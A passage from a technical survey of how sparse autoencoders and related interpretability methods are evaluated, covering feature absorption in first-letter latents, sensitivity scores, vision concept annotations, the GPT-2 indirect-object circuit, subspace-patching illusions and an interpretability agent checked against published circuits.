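In both autoencoders, removing a latent tended to affect its matching feature more selectively when the geometric match was better. The correlation was 0.86 in the good autoencoder but 0.47 in the poor one, so cosine similarity was less informative where checking was most needed. Both figures come from a single training run, with about 20 features per autoencoder. Bal also tried the method on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using 83 concepts defined by short lists of prompts. Even with the threshold for a match lowered to 0.5, only seven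 concepts had one, which is too few to estimate a rate, and one of the seven latents never fired.

### How closely planted features resemble real ones

Researchers build synthetic activations as sums of fixed directions. If some concepts in a language model lie along curved surfaces, as Barez and colleagues report, these experiments don't cover them. Features may also interfere with each other more in the 100-dimensional data of Korznikov and colleagues than in a language model. An activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions. If 160 features with random directions and similar strengths were active at once, the interference in each dot product would have a standard deviation of about 0.26 of a feature's strength, compared with roughly 0.5 in the toy data. Nobody knows how many features are active at once in Gemma, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to apply the 7–9% figure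 to language models.

Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic features fire independently, unlike real ones, and argue that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder. They also warn against trusting TopK's success, which they conclude is an artefact of the simplified setting, because versions of TopK with parts fixed at random values scored close to the fully trained one on Gemma. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it seems. TopK kept its lead on SynthSAEBench, where features do depend on one another. Gemma's true features are unknown, so the comparison there had to use the standard scores, which Korznikov and colleagues themselves argue cannot be used to determine whether an autoencoder has found real features. TopK might recover more features than its rivals on Gemma without those scores showing it.

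Family trees make synthetic data more realistic, but the conclusions still depend on details that researchers have to guess. Chanin repeated part of his audit on three variants of SynthSAEBench. The correlation between SCR and MCC was 0.90 when strengths varied more widely, and −0.10 when features fired one and a half times as often. For single features out of reach, sparse probing had a correlation of 0.13 when features were rare and 0.73 when they fired more often, probably because other latents then indirectly indicated their presence. Each variant had only five trained autoencoders, so the figures are rough. They suggest that a metric's performance on one synthetic model may not carry over to another, let alone to a language model whose true feature frequencies are unknown.

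Some evidence suggests that real representations behave like the planted ones in at least one respect. If a model's activations are sums of fixed features, autoencoders of different sizes should find the same frequent features. Peng and colleagues tested this on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions found with 4,096 latents had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger autoencoder, and more frequent features were more likely to persist. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, gave a median overlap of 1% and a maximum of 15%.

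These results fit the idea that autoencoders learn frequent features first, and they make it less likely that autoencoders only reflect the quirks of one dataset. They do not show that the shared directions are the model's own features, since the same training method could favour the same directions for other reasons. Embedding models also differ from the inner layers of text-generating models, which are the subject of most autoencoder research. In every pair of text collections, at least 41% of the directions had no match. These could be rare features that only one autoencoder learned, or artefacts that it produced.

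## First-letter features: a labelled concept in a real language model

In synthetic activations, every true feature is known, but the activations may not resemble those of a language model. Researchers can instead study a real model and limit themselves to one concept for which the correct label is known for every input. The first letter of a word suits this well because a short program can label every token in the vocabulary unambiguously, and language models clearly have the information, since they can usually name the letter when asked.

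Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used this concept to test sparse autoencoders. Their prompts list a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and end with a new word whose first letter the model must supply. They recorded Gemma-2-2B's activations at the new word and used them to train linear probes, which served as the reference. They trained the probes on 80% of the words to recognise the first letter and tested them on the rest.

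### Comparing latents with the probes

For each letter, Chanin and colleagues searched autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind published for its Gemma 2 models. They picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's direction. Usually one or two latents were clearly closer than the rest. The researchers then treated the chosen latent as a detector that predicts the letter whenever it fires.

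No autoencoder had letter latents that matched the probes' F1 scores. Dictionaries with few active latents per token (a low $L_0$) tended to produce detectors with high precision (most firings were correct) but low recall (they missed many words with the letter). Dictionaries with a high $L_0$ tended to produce detectors with low precision but high recall. Average F1 was highest at an $L_0$ of about 25–50 in layers 0 to 12 and 50–100 in later layers, but the best value differed from letter to letter.

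A probe trained on letter labels should beat a latent trained without any labels, so the gap alone is not alarming. The source of some of the misses was more worrying.

### Why one latent misses the word "short"

In an autoencoder for layer 3 with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81. If it fired only on words that start with S, that score would mean it fires on about 68% of them. It does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can name its first letter.

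Another latent, 1085, fires on variants of "short". Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly. It therefore contributes roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction on these tokens as latent 6510 does on other tokens.

To check whether the model relies on this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set one latent at a time to zero and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the average for the other 25. Removing latent 1085 had a far larger effect than removing any other. Because a latent for the word "short" could have affected the answer for other reasons, they then took the S direction out of latent 1085 and repeated the test. Removing what was left had no significant effect. They call this *feature absorption*: the specific latent has absorbed the general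 feature, and the general latent no longer fires on that word.

### How the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

A small example shows why training leads to this. Let $P$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $C$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. An ordinary S-word has the activation $P$, and "short" has the activation $P+C$. Suppose 20% of tokens are ordinary S-words and 5% are "short". Chanin and colleagues used these frequencies in their toy model, and they are much higher than in real text.

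A dictionary can handle this with one latent for $P$ and one for $C$. It can also use one latent for $P$ and one for $P+C$, with an encoder that keeps the $P$ latent at zero on "short".

| Input | Share of tokens | Strengths with separate latents | Strengths with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary S-word | 20% | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| "short" | 5% | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Anything else | 75% | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
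| Average sparsity penalty | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, but absorption has a lower penalty. Chanin and colleagues prove this for intermediate cases too. If a share $\delta$ of the parent direction moves into the child's latent, the average penalty is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10},$$

where $p_{11}$ is how often parent and child occur together and $p_{10}$ is how often the parent occurs alone. The penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, so training has no reason to stop halfway. The proof allows the combined direction $P+C$ to have length 1.41. Where designers fix every dictionary direction at length 1, the latent has to fire at 1.41 instead, and the average penalty in the example becomes 0.27. That is still lower than 0.30.

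The standard scores therefore can't be used to detect absorption. Explained variance is 1 for both dictionaries, and $L_0$ is better for the one with the misleading latent. Different dictionaries also reconstructed the synthetic family trees equally well, but here the penalty favours the dictionary in which the parent's latent has gaps.

Experiments with small artificial datasets agreed with the proof. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they fired independently, but absorption appeared when one could fire only together with another. Absorption also appeared without an L1 penalty, in a BatchTopK autoencoder, where using one fewer active latent on some inputs leaves more for others. In less tidy data, absorption was often partial. When the parent's strength varied, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00 on a typical input that also contained the child.

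### Measuring how often absorption happens

To measure absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues followed four steps for each letter:

1. They found the latents that together act as the letter's detector, adding a latent only if it raised F1 by more than 0.03. This allows for harmless splits, such as separate latents for capital L and small L.
2. They collected the words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of these latents fired.
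3. They estimated how much each remaining latent contributed to the model's answer.
4. They counted a word as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0 and its direction had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. If the probe classifies 500 S-words correctly, the letter latents miss 100 of them, and 60 of those 100 pass the last step, the rate is 60/500, or 12%.

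Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested. These included the Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and others they trained on Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Alibaba's Qwen2 0.5B. Absorption rates were higher in wider and sparser autoencoders and varied a lot between letters. The researchers consider their measure conservative because it excludes words for which several latents share the absorbed direction or the letter latent still fires weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so removing a latent at the word itself changes little.

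The version of the score in *SAEBench* (2025) avoids this limit by dropping the test of the model's answer. It measures how much of the letter direction in the reconstruction comes from absorbing latents:

$$\text{absorption score}=\frac{\sum_{i\in \text{absorbing}} a_i\,(d_i\cdot p)}{\sum_{i\in \text{absorbing}} a_i\,(d_i\cdot p)+\sum_{i\in \text{main}} a_i\,(d_i\cdot p)},$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of latent $i$, $d_i$ its direction and $p$ the probe's direction. In the toy case above, the main latent supplies 0.22 of a parent feature with strength 1.00. This score is then about 0.78 if the reconstruction is exact, while the original rate counts no absorption at all, since the main latent still fires. The price is that the score no longer provides evidence that the model uses the absorbing latent.

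*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports SAEBench absorption scores for autoencoders on four layers of Gemma-2-2B. The scores range from 24 to 36 out of 100, each plus or minus about 20 points. These autoencoders explained only 17–22% of the variance, so their scores may not be typical.

A low absorption score can also mean that the dictionary has no proper letter latent, so there is nothing to absorb. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) repeated the letter test and again found more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries. However, in ReLU autoencoders with an $L_0$ below about 50, the letter latents fired on only 9–70% of the words starting with that letter, and no other latent absorbed the rest. Chanin left absorption out of his later audit of SAEBench because the score diagnoses one specific failure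 and does not measure general quality.

The term "absorption" also has more than one meaning, so two scores with that name may measure different failures. In *HiPACE* (2026), it means that a dictionary keeps a shared direction, such as "fruit", instead of separate latents for apples, bananas and pears. This is nearly the reverse of the first-letter case, where the specific latent for "short" takes over from the general one for "starts with S". *HiPACE* derives the sparsity penalty at which the shared direction starts to give a lower loss, $\lambda_c=\alpha^2k/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of active children and $\alpha$ is the scale of what distinguishes them. With three children and $\alpha=0.5$, this penalty is 0.375.

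### What inspection would have concluded

Nearly all the passages on which latent 6510 fires most strongly would show it firing on words that begin with S, so "starts with S" would be a reasonable description. Reading more passages on which it fires would do little to reveal the S-words it misses. Suppose a latent fires on 680 of 1,000 S-words and on nothing else. Someone could read all 680 firings without finding an error, because they don't include the 320 misses.

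To find the misses, a researcher has to check inputs where the latent did not fire and identify those where it should have. This is trivial with letters, but a newly discovered latent comes without labels. If it does not fire on "short", it may have missed a case of a general feature, or the feature may be narrower than its description. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the absorption test from letters to families of concepts, but still requires a label for each concept.

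The gaps may also matter for people who want to control a model. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter that Gemma-2-2B named by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on another. With the best autoencoders this worked fairly well on average, but the edit succeeded completely for some words and had no effect for others. Absorption would produce failures like these, because switching off a latent that is already at zero changes nothing, but Chanin and colleagues don't establish how many it caused.

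### Estimating missed cases without labels

When a feature has no labels, a language model can write test cases for it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a latent's *sensitivity* as the probability that it fires on texts similar to those that activate it. They searched two million tokens for passages that activate the latent and kept 15 short excerpts, with the activating tokens marked. They then told GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts that preserved what the excerpts had in common and varied only what varied among them. The sensitivity score is the share of the new texts on which the latent fires.

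The generator receives no written description of the latent. If it did, a new text's failure to activate the latent could be due to either the description or the latent. In early trials, adding automatically generated descriptions made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because many descriptions were too general.

Tian and colleagues first examined a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about a million latents. Sensitivity correlated with the explanation score at only 0.24. Of 1,347 latents with an explanation score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. So about 6% of the latents that count as well explained on a standard score seem to miss at least half of the texts they should fire on.

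That conclusion holds only if the new texts are fair tests. Human raters compared texts with excerpts that had activated a latent, without knowing whether each text had also activated it. They rated 79% of the 62 texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the excerpts, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated to the excerpts.

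Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 in Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, so the share of misses roughly doubled. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often latents fire. They report the same trend in smaller autoencoders of seven designs, including Matryoshka, which was designed to solve problems with wide dictionaries.

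The evidence from the smaller autoencoders depends heavily on which latents are included. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 excerpts, then those that stopped firing on more than 10% of their excerpts once the surrounding text was removed. For Gemma-2-2B, average sensitivity before the second filter drops from 0.92 with about 4,000 latents to 0.78–0.89 with 65,000. After that filter, the decline almost disappears, with averages of 0.984 and 0.978–0.986. In Gemma Scope, the decline held at every cutoff they tried, but the filters removed 51% of the latents at the smallest width and 79% at the largest. That result therefore covers a smaller share of the latents in wider dictionaries, and probably the simpler ones.

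Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, reached a different conclusion about what lowers sensitivity. They tested whether latents keep firing when a text is paraphrased, using TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 with three widths and three limits on active latents. For their less frequent latents, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as the limit rose from 32 to 128, while reconstruction improved. Width changed sensitivity by less than two points. Tian and colleagues had found that width reduced sensitivity and more active latents increased it.

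The two results can both be right, because the experiments differ. The widest dictionary of Huang and colleagues has 12,288 latents, far fewer than any dictionary in the Gemma Scope comparison. Their "rare" latents fire on 0.5–5% of tokens, hundreds of times as often as the rarest latents that Tian and colleagues accepted. The explanation Huang and colleagues give is also specific to TopK, where a latent barely above the cutoff is easily displaced when the wording changes. Among the activations closest to the cutoff, 94% disappeared in the paraphrase.

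Paraphrasing is a doubtful test for some latents. If a paraphrase replaces "short" with "brief", a perfect detector for the letter S should stop firing, but the test would count this as a failure. For this reason, Huang and colleagues accept that sensitivity is not "a semantic oracle". The method of Tian and colleagues works better here, because a generator given 15 marked S-words can identify the letter and write more of them.

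That method works only if the generator correctly infers the concept from positive examples alone. If a letter latent misses a third of all S-words, about three of ten new texts should fail to activate it, and the score would reveal the problem without any labels. But if the latent misses only 5% of S-words, there is a 60% chance that all ten texts activate it and it receives a perfect score, so a few absorbed words could easily go unnoticed.

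The generator can also infer too broad a concept. If a latent fires only on watermelons in recipes and the generator writes about a watermelon-eating contest, the latent gets a low score for correctly not firing. The human check makes this error less likely but can't rule it out, because the raters also judged resemblance from activating examples. If the network makes a distinction that neither the generator nor the raters notice, the latent would wrongly appear to have failed.

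### Scoring vision autoencoders against annotations

Large collections of labelled photographs let researchers test many concepts at once. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used two such collections in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. CUB contains bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as the pattern on the breast, and COCO contains everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them. The researchers trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2.

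For each attribute, they chose up to three latents and treated the attribute as present whenever any of them fired. The matching score is the F1 of this combined detector, averaged over attributes. Combining latents this way suits a concept that has split into varieties, such as capital and lowercase L, but not one that has split into parts. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a striped belly represented by one latent for stripes and another for bellies. A detector that fires for either would also fire on a plain belly.

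A latent may match an attribute only because the two tend to occur together, so Klotz and colleagues added a test with edited images. An image generator changed one attribute of a photograph, such as a solid breast to a spotted one, and kept the rest as similar as possible. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. If the share of images in which the "spotted" latents fire rises from 30% to 70%, and the share for the "solid" latents drops from 60% to 30%, the score is $0.4-(-0.3)=0.7$.

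Both scores were clearly lower for untrained autoencoders, which was not true of every older measure tested. Combining latents gave better matches than using single latents, but all autoencoders stayed well below supervised probes. For TopK on the bird photographs, matching improved up to 2,048 latents, while the score on edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. Across all autoencoders for COCO, the two scores were uncorrelated when latents were combined and negatively correlated when they were used singly. Choosing a dictionary by its match with the labels could therefore lead to one whose latents respond poorly when the attribute changes.

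Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can be no better or more detailed than the annotations. This is a serious limit for discovery, because the matching score averages over attributes and not over latents. Even if each of the 312 bird attributes matched three different latents, only 936 of the 4,096 latents in the largest dictionary would affect the score. A latent for wet feathers might correspond to something the image model represents and uses, but if no annotator recorded wet feathers, the latent either doesn't affect the score or looks like a poor detector for some overlapping attribute. The edited images don't help, since each edit also starts from an annotated attribute. The labels therefore provide no evidence about whether most latents in a large dictionary correspond to something the model represents and uses.

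## The indirect-object circuit: a traced mechanism as the answer key

For a few narrow tasks, researchers can check a score against a traced calculation instead of annotations. In the best-known case, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject.

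Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on this task, probably because its measure requires the right name to outrank every other word, not just the other name.

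The usual measure of performance is the *logit difference*, which is finer than accuracy. A logit is the score a language model gives each possible next word before turning the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the indirect object's logit minus the subject's. The difference averages 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

### How GPT-2 small picks the name

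Most of the computation happens in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from earlier words to later ones. A head computes a *query* at the current word and compares it with *keys* at the earlier words. The better a key matches, the more the head copies from that word. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and "head 9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

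Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to a later part of the model with what the same head produces when the sentence contains three unrelated names. A large fall in the logit difference showed that the connection mattered. Put in the order in which the model runs, the main steps are:

1. At the second "John", several early heads register that the name has occurred before, and where.
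2. At the last word, four *S-inhibition heads* (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) pick this information up and pass it on.
3. Three *name mover heads* (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) use it to attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and copy the name they attend to into the output.

The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one containing the repeated name and the other its position (first or second in the opening clause). The position signal has the larger effect and is the feature later researchers have studied most.

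The full circuit has 26 heads, including two that make the right answer less likely. Eight others are backups, which Wang and colleagues discovered by accident when they removed all three name movers. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A necessity score for the name movers would therefore be about 0.05, although in the intact model they contribute more to the right answer than any other heads.

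With everything outside the circuit switched off, the remaining heads reach 87% of the full model's logit difference. This is weaker support for the circuit than it seems, because a less complete circuit, without the backup and opposing heads, scored better. Its gap from the full model was 0.1, against 0.46 for the full circuit. A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compares the results. These stayed close for random sets of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets for which they differed by up to 3.09, nearly the full model's entire logit difference, so the circuit is missing something that helps with the task.

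One known gap is the role of the MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which process each word separately between the attention layers. Wang and colleagues left this to later work. They found that removing any single MLP layer except the first left performance good, but removing all of them destroyed it.

### A dictionary built from the known variables

If the circuit is roughly right, three facts about a sentence should describe what its heads represent: the indirect object (IO), the subject (S) and the order of the two names (Pos). Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used these variables to build a dictionary by hand. At each place in the circuit, they approximated the activation for a prompt $p$ as

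$$a(p)\approx \bar a+u_{\text{IO}}+u_{\text{S}}+u_{\text{Pos}} ,$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activation and each $u$ is a vector for one value of one variable. The vector for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over all prompts with that property, minus $\bar a$. This simple recipe works because the templates choose the three variables independently. For correlated variables, Makelov and colleagues recommend a regression.

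To change Mary to Anna inside the model, a researcher subtracts Mary's vector and adds Anna's. The test compares this edit with copying over the whole activation from a run on a sentence that contains Anna. Both gave the same next word more than 80% of the time. For the subject, the test had little power, because leaving the activation alone often gave the same answer. The hand-built dictionary is therefore a demanding but attainable standard for an autoencoder at the same place in the model.

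Makelov and colleagues compared it with two kinds of autoencoder. They trained one kind on the task's own sentences and the other on ordinary web text. There were three tests:

- *Approximation.* The model runs on the dictionary's reconstructions, as for loss recovered, but the score is its performance on the task. The researchers also remove the reconstructions, keeping only the error, and see whether the model fails.
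- *Control.* They take two prompts that differ in one variable. An algorithm then swaps a limited number of latents to bring the first activation as close as possible to the second. It ignores what the latents mean, so a dictionary without a single readable latent could pass.
- *Interpretability.* They look for a property of the sentence that matches when a latent fires, score the match by F1, and check whether the well-matched latents matter to the output.

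The task-trained autoencoders approximated the activations clearly but not drastically worse than the hand-built dictionary, and the web-trained ones were worse still. The differences in control were larger. The hand-built dictionary changes a variable by removing one vector and adding another. Editing two to six latents in the task-trained autoencoders could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. Edits with the web-trained ones often took 32 or more latents to have a measurable effect, and sometimes discarded nearly the whole reconstruction, which is close to replacing the activation outright.

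As a baseline, Makelov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the task's sentences with the dictionary directions fixed at random values. These were much worse at control than ordinary task-trained autoencoders, and the web-trained autoencoders were only about as good as this baseline.

Yet the web-trained autoencoders did well on interpretability. Many of their latents had high F1 scores, and the types of latent resembled those in the task-trained dictionaries and fitted the roles that Wang and colleagues had given to the heads. Part of this success may come from the scoring, which allowed a latent to match any union of up to 30 names and kept the best match. Someone who judged these dictionaries only by their readable latents would have missed that they were no better than random directions for changing the model's behavior.

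This is stronger evidence about the scores than about autoencoders in general. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their autoencoders thoroughly, and most of the web-trained ones recovered only 40–90% of the loss. The algorithm also chose latents by distance between activations rather than by their effect on the output, so better edits may exist.

### Two failures that the hand-built dictionary exposed

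The queries of head 10.0 depend about equally on the indirect object and the subject. Removing either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5. But across a wide range of training settings, the task-trained autoencoders learned many latents for individual indirect objects and few for individual subjects. Makelov and colleagues call this *occlusion*.

Synthetic experiments had shown that autoencoders favour frequent features, but frequency is an unlikely cause here because every sentence has exactly one name of each kind. The vectors for indirect objects are slightly longer, however, and artificially weakening them led the autoencoders to find more subjects. The squared error in the training objective makes this plausible, because omitting a feature of length 1 adds 1 unit of error and omitting one of length 0.9 adds 0.81, regardless of how much either feature affects the answer.

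The autoencoders had the opposite problem with the order of the names, *over-splitting*. The order has two possible values, so two latents would be enough, but the autoencoders often used ten or more. Each fired on a small group of sentences with the same order and no other obvious property in common. A latent that fires on a tenth of the sentences in which the indirect object comes first, and on no others, would look like noise because its F1 score for that property is only 0.18.

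Autoencoders trained with different random seeds or data found more similar fragments than chance would predict, so overfitting does not fully explain them. In a toy model with two clusters of points, a suitably random dictionary with many latents achieves a lower training loss than the ideal dictionary with one latent per cluster, even with unlimited data, so the objective can again favor the worse description. Makelov and colleagues add that the autoencoder has not necessarily failed, since the two-valued variable may not be part of the most compact description of the model's activations.

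As with the missed S-words, someone inspecting the latents for head 10.0 would not notice that the ones for subjects are missing unless they already knew that the head uses the subject.

### How a patch can open an unused pathway

Instead of training a dictionary, researchers can search for a single direction that controls a behaviour. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) does this by gradient descent. It looks for a direction $v$ of length 1 such that copying the activation's value along $v$ from sentence $A$ into sentence $B$ changes the answer as intended:

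$$h_B' = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v .$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can work even if the model does not store the feature along $v$.

An example with two numbers shows why. Suppose a layer's first number is $+1$ if the indirect object comes first and $-1$ if it comes second, but no later part of the model uses it. The second number is 0 for every sentence, although changing it would affect the rest of the model. If the layer's output is twice the second number, the output is always 0 and the layer contributes nothing to the task.

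Now take $h_A=(1,0)$ and $h_B=(-1,0)$, and patch along the diagonal $v=(0.71,\,0.71)$. The values along $v$ are 0.71 and −0.71, a difference of 1.41, so the patch adds $1.41\,v=(1,1)$ to $h_B$:

| Patched part of the layer | New activation | Layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction | (0, 1) | 2 |

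Only the diagonal patch changes the output. The first number differs between the two sentences, and the second affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction *causally disconnected* and the second *dormant*. Patching along the diagonal uses the difference in the first number to change the second. This gives the activation (0, 1), which no sentence produces. If an output of 2 happens to push the model towards the other name, the experiment appears to show where the layer stores the order of the names.

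MLP layers leave a lot of room for this. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 internal numbers and compresses them into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 internal dimensions have no effect on later layers. The researchers ran DAS on the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and on the *residual stream* after that layer. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the model, on average, gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one, which is the aim of the patch.

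| Patched part of the model | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part only | 13.9% | 0.4% |

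The MLP results follow the example's pattern. One direction has a large effect, the layer as a whole has none, and most of the effect disappears when the part of the direction that no later computation uses is removed. The test sentences used new names and templates, so overfitting doesn't explain the effect. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

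The residual direction, by contrast, keeps most of its effect without the disconnected part. It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names (about 0.03 would be typical by chance). This comparison was possible only because Wang and colleagues had already identified the name movers.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of that direction. They also showed that such patches are roughly equivalent to a popular method of editing facts by changing a layer's weights. This would explain an earlier finding that the editing method works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

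### What the reply disputes

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as real facts about how the network represents information. Their main technical argument is that removing the disconnected part can also discredit a direction that plainly carries the signal.

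They take their example from the paper they criticise. A tiny network turns an input $x$ into the three internal numbers $(x,0,x)$ and weights them by $(0,2,1)$, so its output is $x$. The third number carries the signal, but its direction, $(0,0,1)$, has a disconnected part, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$. Removing that part leaves $(0,0.4,0.2)$. If $x=1$ and the patch comes from an input of 5, patching the whole direction gives an output of 5. Patching only what is left gives 1.8, so the output moves by a fifth of the intended change.

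The calculation depends on leaving the vector at its shortened length, but the patching formula requires length 1. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales the vector and say that this would make the discrepancy larger, but rescaling removes the discrepancy. At length 1 the vector is $(0,\,0.89,\,0.45)$, and patching along it gives exactly 5. The illusory direction in this network, $(0.71,\,0.71,\,0)$, then passes the test too, because the output depends on a single combination of the three numbers and both directions leave the same remainder. The example still shows that the test is unreliable by itself, but because it misses an illusion, not because it rejects a good direction. This weakness does not carry over to the MLP in GPT-2, because that MLP has hundreds of output dimensions.

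The other objection concerns the metric. Wu and colleagues count how many answers flip, and regard 4% as finding nothing, since they routinely see far higher values (around 85% in one study). They point out that if a patch lowers the probability a model gives the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves with no visible change in behaviour. This is true, but GPT-2 small is usually much more confident. If its usual odds are about 33 to 1, a 46.7% fall in the logit difference lowers them to about 6 to 1, a substantial shift for one layer. Makelov and colleagues argue that three such components together would reliably flip the answer. The percentage fall in logit difference can therefore make a trivial change look large, while counting flips misses components that each contribute only part of an effect.

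The two teams agree on the measurements but dispute what the MLP direction means. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they flipped 70% of answers through the residual stream and 4% through the MLP, almost the same as before. But one can also describe the two-number layer as having two diagonal directions that both carry the order of the names and always cancel each other out unless one is patched. Both descriptions fit the mathematics equally well, and Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true explanation that would settle the dispute.

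They still think cancellation is the less likely explanation, and their best evidence is the experiment with random weights. If a search finds such a direction in a layer that has learned nothing, finding one in a trained layer is weak evidence of what that layer learned. Wu and colleagues have a stronger case about the experiment on facts, where each search used a single pair of facts. A direction found that way may only insert the second answer, without revealing how the model stores facts.

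Even without a traced circuit, researchers can test a newly discovered direction by also patching the whole component and seeing whether the results agree. If they disagree, someone has to judge what the component normally does, and even the indirect-object circuit gives limited help with that. The case against the layer 8 MLP rests partly on the fact that removing it does little harm, but the backup heads show how misleading such evidence can be.

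### Marking an agent against published circuits

Published circuits can also serve as an answer key for checking written explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, and gave it circuits for six tasks that researchers had already analysed. For each attention head or MLP, the agent proposed hypotheses, ran experiments such as activation patching, and described the component's role. It averaged about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar roles.

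A second language model, GPT-5, read each description and chose the published role that fitted best. The researchers counted how often it chose the role the experts had given that component, and also compared the agent's groups with the experts'. Agreement was fairly high by these measures but usually not perfect. High agreement is less impressive for the circuit that compares numbers, because it has only two published groups and a random choice between them would be right half the time. A simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and wrote its description in one go, did about as well as the agent.

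Some of the disagreements pointed to problems in the answer key. In a different model, Pythia-160M, experts had labelled head 2.6 of the indirect-object circuit a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word just before. The agent did not find that the head did this consistently. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of general text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may still be fair for the original sentences, but it is doubtful as a general description, and a system that questioned it would lose marks. In a task about which object is in which box, experts had described a large group of heads as fetching the object's value, but several of those heads did not do so consistently.

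Agreement can also be misleading, because the model may have been trained on the paper. When asked directly, without running any experiments, Claude listed the heads of the indirect-object circuit and their roles. It named exactly the three name movers and four S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues reported. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recalling the task. This was not obvious from the agent's ordinary work, because it never mentioned recognising the task, most of its descriptions avoided the published terms, and it still made mistakes. For the task with boxes, Claude did not appear to know the paper but could guess an algorithm close to the published one.

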